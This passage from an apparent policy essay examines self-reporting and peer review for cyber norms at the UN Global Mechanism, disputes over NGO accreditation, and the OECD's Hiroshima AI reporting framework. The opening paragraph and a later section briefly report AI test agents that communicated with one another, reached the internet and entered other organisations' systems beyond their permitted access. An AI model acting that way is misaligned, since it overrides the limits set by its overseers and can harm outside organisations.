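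Staff can also report only what they understand. In late May an OpenAI team saw agents communicating with one another and reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. On 27 June an alert pointed to the same activity, and the employees on call decided the test could continue. When OpenAI's leaders dealt with a related security problem in early July, they did not know how much the agents had been communicating. The agents entered Hugging Face's systems within days. Nobody seems to have hidden anything from the leaders. The people who had seen the warning signs had not realised they were worth a complaint.

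## Can self-reporting and peer review work without attribution?

Reporting mechanisms don't require anyone to trace an attack, because every government or company is asked what it has done to keep its promises, even if no one suspects it of breaking them.

Governments debated the norms on 21 July 2026 at the Global Mechanism's first plenary. Vanuatu's delegate asked what the norms require in practice and "how do we know they are being met?", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026).

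### What governments already report

In 2024 the UN working group that preceded the Global Mechanism drew up a voluntary checklist of practical actions for carrying out each norm. A government can use it to see what it still has to do, such as identifying its critical infrastructure or setting up a procedure for reporting software flaws, but nobody grades the result. Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* says the checklist had broad support, but the group's final report in 2025 kept it for further discussion without adopting it. More than half of the speakers in the July 2026 debate supported using or developing it. Israel wanted it carefully revisited, and Iran wanted any negotiations on it to run alongside work on new norms. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations has already finished its own checklist.

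UNIDIR's national survey is a questionnaire on how a government carries out the whole UN framework, including the norms. Canada told the plenary that it had recently published its answers on UNIDIR's website.

The points-of-contact directory lists officials whom other governments can contact during a cyber incident. UN expert groups recommended such a list in 2013 and 2015, according to UNIDIR's *Confidence-Building Measures* (2026). By February 2025 it had 116 countries, or 60% of the UN's 193 members, and Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025) reports that a simulation exercise to test it was due the next month. A victim can use the directory to ask for help with an attack that passes through another country without accusing that country's government. The EU considers it most useful where governments have no other direct channel (CADE's *EU outlines priorities for confidence-building measures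 at UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity*). Even Russia, which wants binding agreements, prioritized improving the directory, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). However, a listing shows only that a government has named a contact, who may not respond.

Governments can also publish their views on how international law applies in cyberspace. Thirty-seven have done so, or 19% of UN members, according to *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026). The African Union and the EU have also issued common positions. Together these cover 81 UN members, but a common text can hide disagreements between them. A national position makes it harder for a government to change its mind when the law becomes inconvenient. For example, a government that has written that due diligence is a binding duty cannot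 easily tell a ransomware victim that the duty is voluntary.

Many states that do not take part probably lack staff rather than willingness. Kiribati's delegate described a young national response team still identifying the country's critical infrastructure, and said that a small state can learn from a checklist what to do, but not how to do it or pay for it.

### What a report can reveal

The EU gave the plenary an overview of how it carries out each norm. For norm (b), on considering all relevant information after an incident, the overview describes which European bodies share information and how member states decide on a response. The Netherlands called the overview a perfect example of self-reporting and proposed turning the checklist into a voluntary reporting instrument.

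According to the EU's delegate, the overview covers laws, policies, institutions and networks. These show how Europe defends itself, but not what its members' intelligence services do abroad. Any report on the norms would have the same problem, because the norms cover both visible steps governments should take and secret acts they should avoid.

| Norm | What a government could report | What could show that the report is wrong |
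|---|---|---|
| (c) Not knowingly allowing attacks from its territory | How it handles warnings from other states | States whose warnings went unanswered |
| (f) Not damaging critical infrastructure | Orders that forbid its forces to do so | An attack traced to those forces, or a leak |
| (g) Protecting its own infrastructure | Its laws, inspections and emergency plans | Auditors, operators and the press |
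| (h) Answering requests for help | How many requests it received and answered | The states that asked |
| (j) Encouraging the reporting of software flaws | Its rules for disclosing flaws that it finds | Evidence that it kept a flaw secret and used it |
| (k) Not harming emergency response teams | Orders that forbid such attacks | An attack traced to its forces, or a leak |

Reviewers can check a self-report on norms (c), (g) and (h) without knowing who carried out any attack. To check one on norms (f) and (k), they need either attribution or information from an insider.

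Governments sometimes report on their secret work. In 2023 Britain published the principles that its National Cyber Force follows in offensive operations, but it described no operation in enough detail for outsiders to check whether the force had followed them. An American report covering the same year said that government agencies had disclosed 39 software flaws to the companies that could fix them. It did not say how many flaws the agencies had kept for their own use, so readers could not tell whether the agencies had disclosed most of the flaws they knew about.

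### How a peer review would run

ICT4Peace has proposed a "States Cyber Peer Review Mechanism" for the operations that governments conduct abroad. The UN already has a similar process for human rights, the Universal Periodic Review. Since 2008, governments have used it to examine one another's records, with each country's turn coming about every five years. A cyber version could follow the same steps. The example below uses an imaginary country and invented numbers.

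1. **Self-report.** In the human rights review, the government first submits a national report. In a cyber review, it could fill in the checklist and describe the rules its armed forces and intelligence services have to follow. The imaginary government writes that it promptly answers every warning about attacks from its networks.
2. **Outside submissions.** The UN human rights office adds a compilation of UN findings and a summary of what campaigners, academics and other outsiders have sent in. In the cyber review, neighbouring countries' response teams report that they sent 40 warnings and received 12 replies.
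3. **Questioning.** Any UN member can question the government in a public session that lasts three and a half hours. A delegate asks why 28 warnings went unanswered. The delegate does not have to claim that the government ordered the attacks, or even know who did.
4. **Recommendations.** Other governments suggest improvements, and three states chosen by lot help to prepare the report. The government under review says which recommendations it supports and merely "notes" the rest. It might agree to answer every warning within five days and publish the yearly totals.
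5. **Follow-up.** At the next review, the government explains what it has done. If it has answered 36 of 40 warnings, its response rate has risen from 30% to 90%.

The procedure favors recommendations with measurable results, because the next reviewers would have nothing to measure if a government had only promised to "strengthen cooperation." But even a high response rate can mislead, since a government could answer every warning by saying it had investigated and found nothing. The reviewers would also need to know how many of the reported servers were still being used in attacks a week later.

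### Whether the human rights review changes conduct

The Universal Periodic Review has no penalties, yet every UN member took part in its first three rounds. Israel missed its original date in January 2013 but appeared that October. The United States did not attend its review in November 2025, which suggests that a powerful government may stay away if it expects little harm.

The evidence on conduct is mixed. UPR Info, a Geneva organisation that follows the process, reported in *Beyond Promises* (2014) that 48% of the recommendations it examined had led to at least some action by mid-cycle. That is encouraging, but some governments had presumably planned those steps anyway, and UPR Info had no comparison group of unreviewed countries. It also relied largely on accounts from governments, campaigners and other organisations.

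In *The relational politics of shame* (2018), Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten found that governments in the review are gentler with their strategic partners, but are more likely to accept a criticism from a partner than a similar one from a state with weaker ties. Accepting a recommendation is only a promise to act on it, but the finding suggests that a cyber review would depend on allies being willing to criticise each other.

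Questions from hostile states may achieve little. In the July debate, Ukraine accused Russia of attacking its energy and telecommunications networks and sheltering ransomware groups. Russia replied that Ukraine was itself a haven for hackers and online fraudsters. Iran and Israel had a similar exchange. Neither exchange produced a fact that a third country could check.

A cyber review would also have less outside evidence than the human rights review. When police torture a prisoner, the prisoner, the family and a lawyer may all be able to testify, but a cyber operation seldom has such witnesses.

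### What states said about accountability in July 2026

Most speakers on norms wanted governments to implement the 11 existing ones before negotiating more. Portugal said this work should eventually lead to "a formal system of mutual accountability". Italy said that being responsible includes being accountable for "actions and non-actions". Vanuatu wanted the thematic groups to discuss what counts as evidence of compliance and offered to describe its own shortcomings. Colombia invited governments to publish how they interpret particular norms, which would be more useful than another general endorsement.

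China proposed new norms on AI, data security, critical infrastructure and supply chains. Iran asked the chair to compile all the proposals for new norms into one draft. Cuba called the existing norms an intermediate step and wanted a binding instrument "with permanent monitoring". It also complained that states use false attributions to justify hostile acts. Ukraine responded to the general argument for binding rules by pointing out that Russia violates the UN Charter, which is binding.

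Cuba and the supporters of voluntary reporting therefore both want some kind of monitoring, though they disagree about its legal basis. They may find it hard to agree on how to do it. The Global Mechanism's consensus rule gives any state "a de facto veto", according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security*. A group of governments could review one another without waiting for the rest, but the states that others most want to question would probably not join.

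Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, three of the most capable cyber powers, gave none of the 35 prepared speeches on the norms. Russia spoke only to answer Ukraine. None of the three committed in that debate to report on its own conduct. The lack of speeches is not evidence that they oppose reporting, because all three took part in other debates that week.

### Who may contradict a government

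A self-report is much more useful if someone who knows better can publicly dispute it. In 2026, 92 non-governmental organisations applied to attend the Global Mechanism's formal meetings, and objections from governments kept out 50 of them. Russia objected to 43. Hakmeh and Kaspar (2026) explain in *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* that a single government can block an organisation without giving a reason, and that the organisation cannot appeal. Both have a stake in the matter because they work with organisations that Russia or other states blocked.

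The dispute took up much of the plenary's first morning. According to the United Nations transcript for 20 July, Russia said its analysis had found that the groups it rejected made "unfounded political attribution" of attacks or spread propaganda against certain countries. Poland answered that this did not describe the blocked research centre at the University of Łódź, which studies international law in cyberspace. The United States said it had not objected to anyone.

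The EU objected to one applicant, the Russian security company Positive Technologies, and published its reasons. Estonia's delegate said that the company's group holds a licence administered by the FSB, Russia's security service, that the company has reportedly supported the FSB as a client, and that the group is under EU sanctions. The delegate also cited the EU's recent accusation that the FSB had infiltrated government networks and sabotaged critical infrastructure. Disputes about attribution therefore affected even who could attend. Other governments could examine the EU's reasons for its single objection, whereas Russia gave one general explanation for its 43 objections.

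Russia's criterion would be especially damaging to a peer review. The organisations that publish attributions often have evidence that could contradict a government's report. If a government can exclude anyone who has accused it of an attack, the reviewers will mostly hear from people who have no evidence against it. The human rights review gives outsiders more protection, because they can submit written information without UN accreditation and no government can veto their submissions.

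The blocked groups can still send written contributions to the Global Mechanism and hold their own events. In Global Partners Digital's *Joint Multistakeholder Statement on the Objections to the Participation of Stakeholders* (2026), more than 30 organisations and experts asked governments to use consistent criteria and explain their objections. They warned that outsiders have far less influence once governments have finished negotiating. Poorer countries may lose the most from these exclusions. New Zealand and Kiribati both said they rely on outside specialists for knowledge that larger governments have in-house.

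Not all the admitted organisations supported the Western position. At a United Nations session for outside groups on 22 July, the Moscow State Institute of International Relations argued that binding agreements would achieve more than voluntary norms.

Governments also disagree about whether the objections apply to the thematic groups. Canada and the United Kingdom say the objections don't apply because those meetings are informal. China, Cuba and Iran want the same rules in both places. China's delegate argued that under different procedures, governments would not take the groups' conclusions seriously and the groups would become little more than a workshop. That concern is reasonable for conclusions that governments are supposed to adopt, but it is a weaker reason to stop a specialist from answering governments' questions.

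### The Hiroshima reporting framework for companies

The G7's voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, published in 2023, came out of talks known as the Hiroshima AI Process. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, opened a reporting framework for companies to explain how they follow it. The questionnaire has seven parts:

- how the company identifies and evaluates risks
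- how it manages those risks and secures its systems
- what it publishes about its models
- how it governs itself and handles incidents
- how it helps people recognise AI-made content
- what research it does on safety and risks to society
- how its work serves wider human interests

The OECD publishes the answers but does not verify them. Most of the questions are about practices, so a company can describe how it usually tests its models without giving results for any of them.

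In *How are AI developers managing risks?* (September 2025), the OECD analysed reports from 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese companies, such as Fujitsu and NEC. Meta and xAI did not submit reports in the first round. The OECD found that many organisations attack their own models to find weaknesses, and that large technology companies tend to have more developed practices than smaller ones. Methods for labelling AI-made content were still at an early stage outside some of the largest companies. These findings rest on the companies' own descriptions, so they have the same weakness as Wang and colleagues' scores for the White House commitments.

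Events in 2026 showed how much such a report can leave out. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all described their risk management to the OECD before their models entered other organisations' systems. Their reports may have described their policies accurately, but readers could not have learned from them that a supplier would connect a test environment to the internet by mistake.

The framework's main advantage is that every company answers the same questions, which makes it easier to see who avoided a question or whose answer weakened a year later. Auditors could make the answers more reliable by checking a few from each company. Companies that signed the White House accord and report to the OECD could give this job to the auditors they have promised to hire.

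### Good reports and covert attacks

The main objection to self-reporting is that a government can truthfully describe excellent laws at home while its intelligence service attacks power stations abroad. The diplomats who write the report may not know about the attacks. A good report could then make later accusations against the government less believable.

Refusing to report may itself look suspicious, as supporters might argue, but how suspicious depends on how many other states report. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 150 of 200 states keep the norms and 50 break them. If only 30 of the compliant states report and no violators do, 170 states are silent, and 50 of those, or 29%, are violators. Violators make up 25% of all states, so silence is almost no evidence of a violation. If 135 of the compliant states report instead, only 65 states are silent, and 77% of them are violators.

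Violators can easily spoil this test by reporting too. If half of them do so in the second case, they submit 25 of the 160 reports, or 16%, and their share of the 40 silent states falls to 63%. Actual participation is much closer to the first case, with 37 published positions on international law, and many governments are silent because they have few lawyers.

A better reply is that a report can replace the norms' vague wording with a definite standard to which others can later hold the government that wrote it. For instance, if a government had reported that its forces never seek access to foreign water systems in peacetime, it could no longer defend a break-in like Volt Typhoon's by saying that norm (f) does not clearly forbid it.

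A government could still deny that its forces were responsible. A report therefore makes a secret attack easier to judge, but the accuser still has to show who carried it out. The government also chooses what to promise, and one that breaks into water systems is unlikely to write that it never does.

The reply is stronger for duties that other governments can observe. If a state has promised to answer warnings within five days, anyone who kept a copy of an unanswered warning can show that it broke its promise. The reply is also stronger for companies. A regulator that suspected a false answer to the OECD might be able to treat it as consumer deception and demand the company's internal records. No one has that power over an intelligence service on behalf of its foreign victims.
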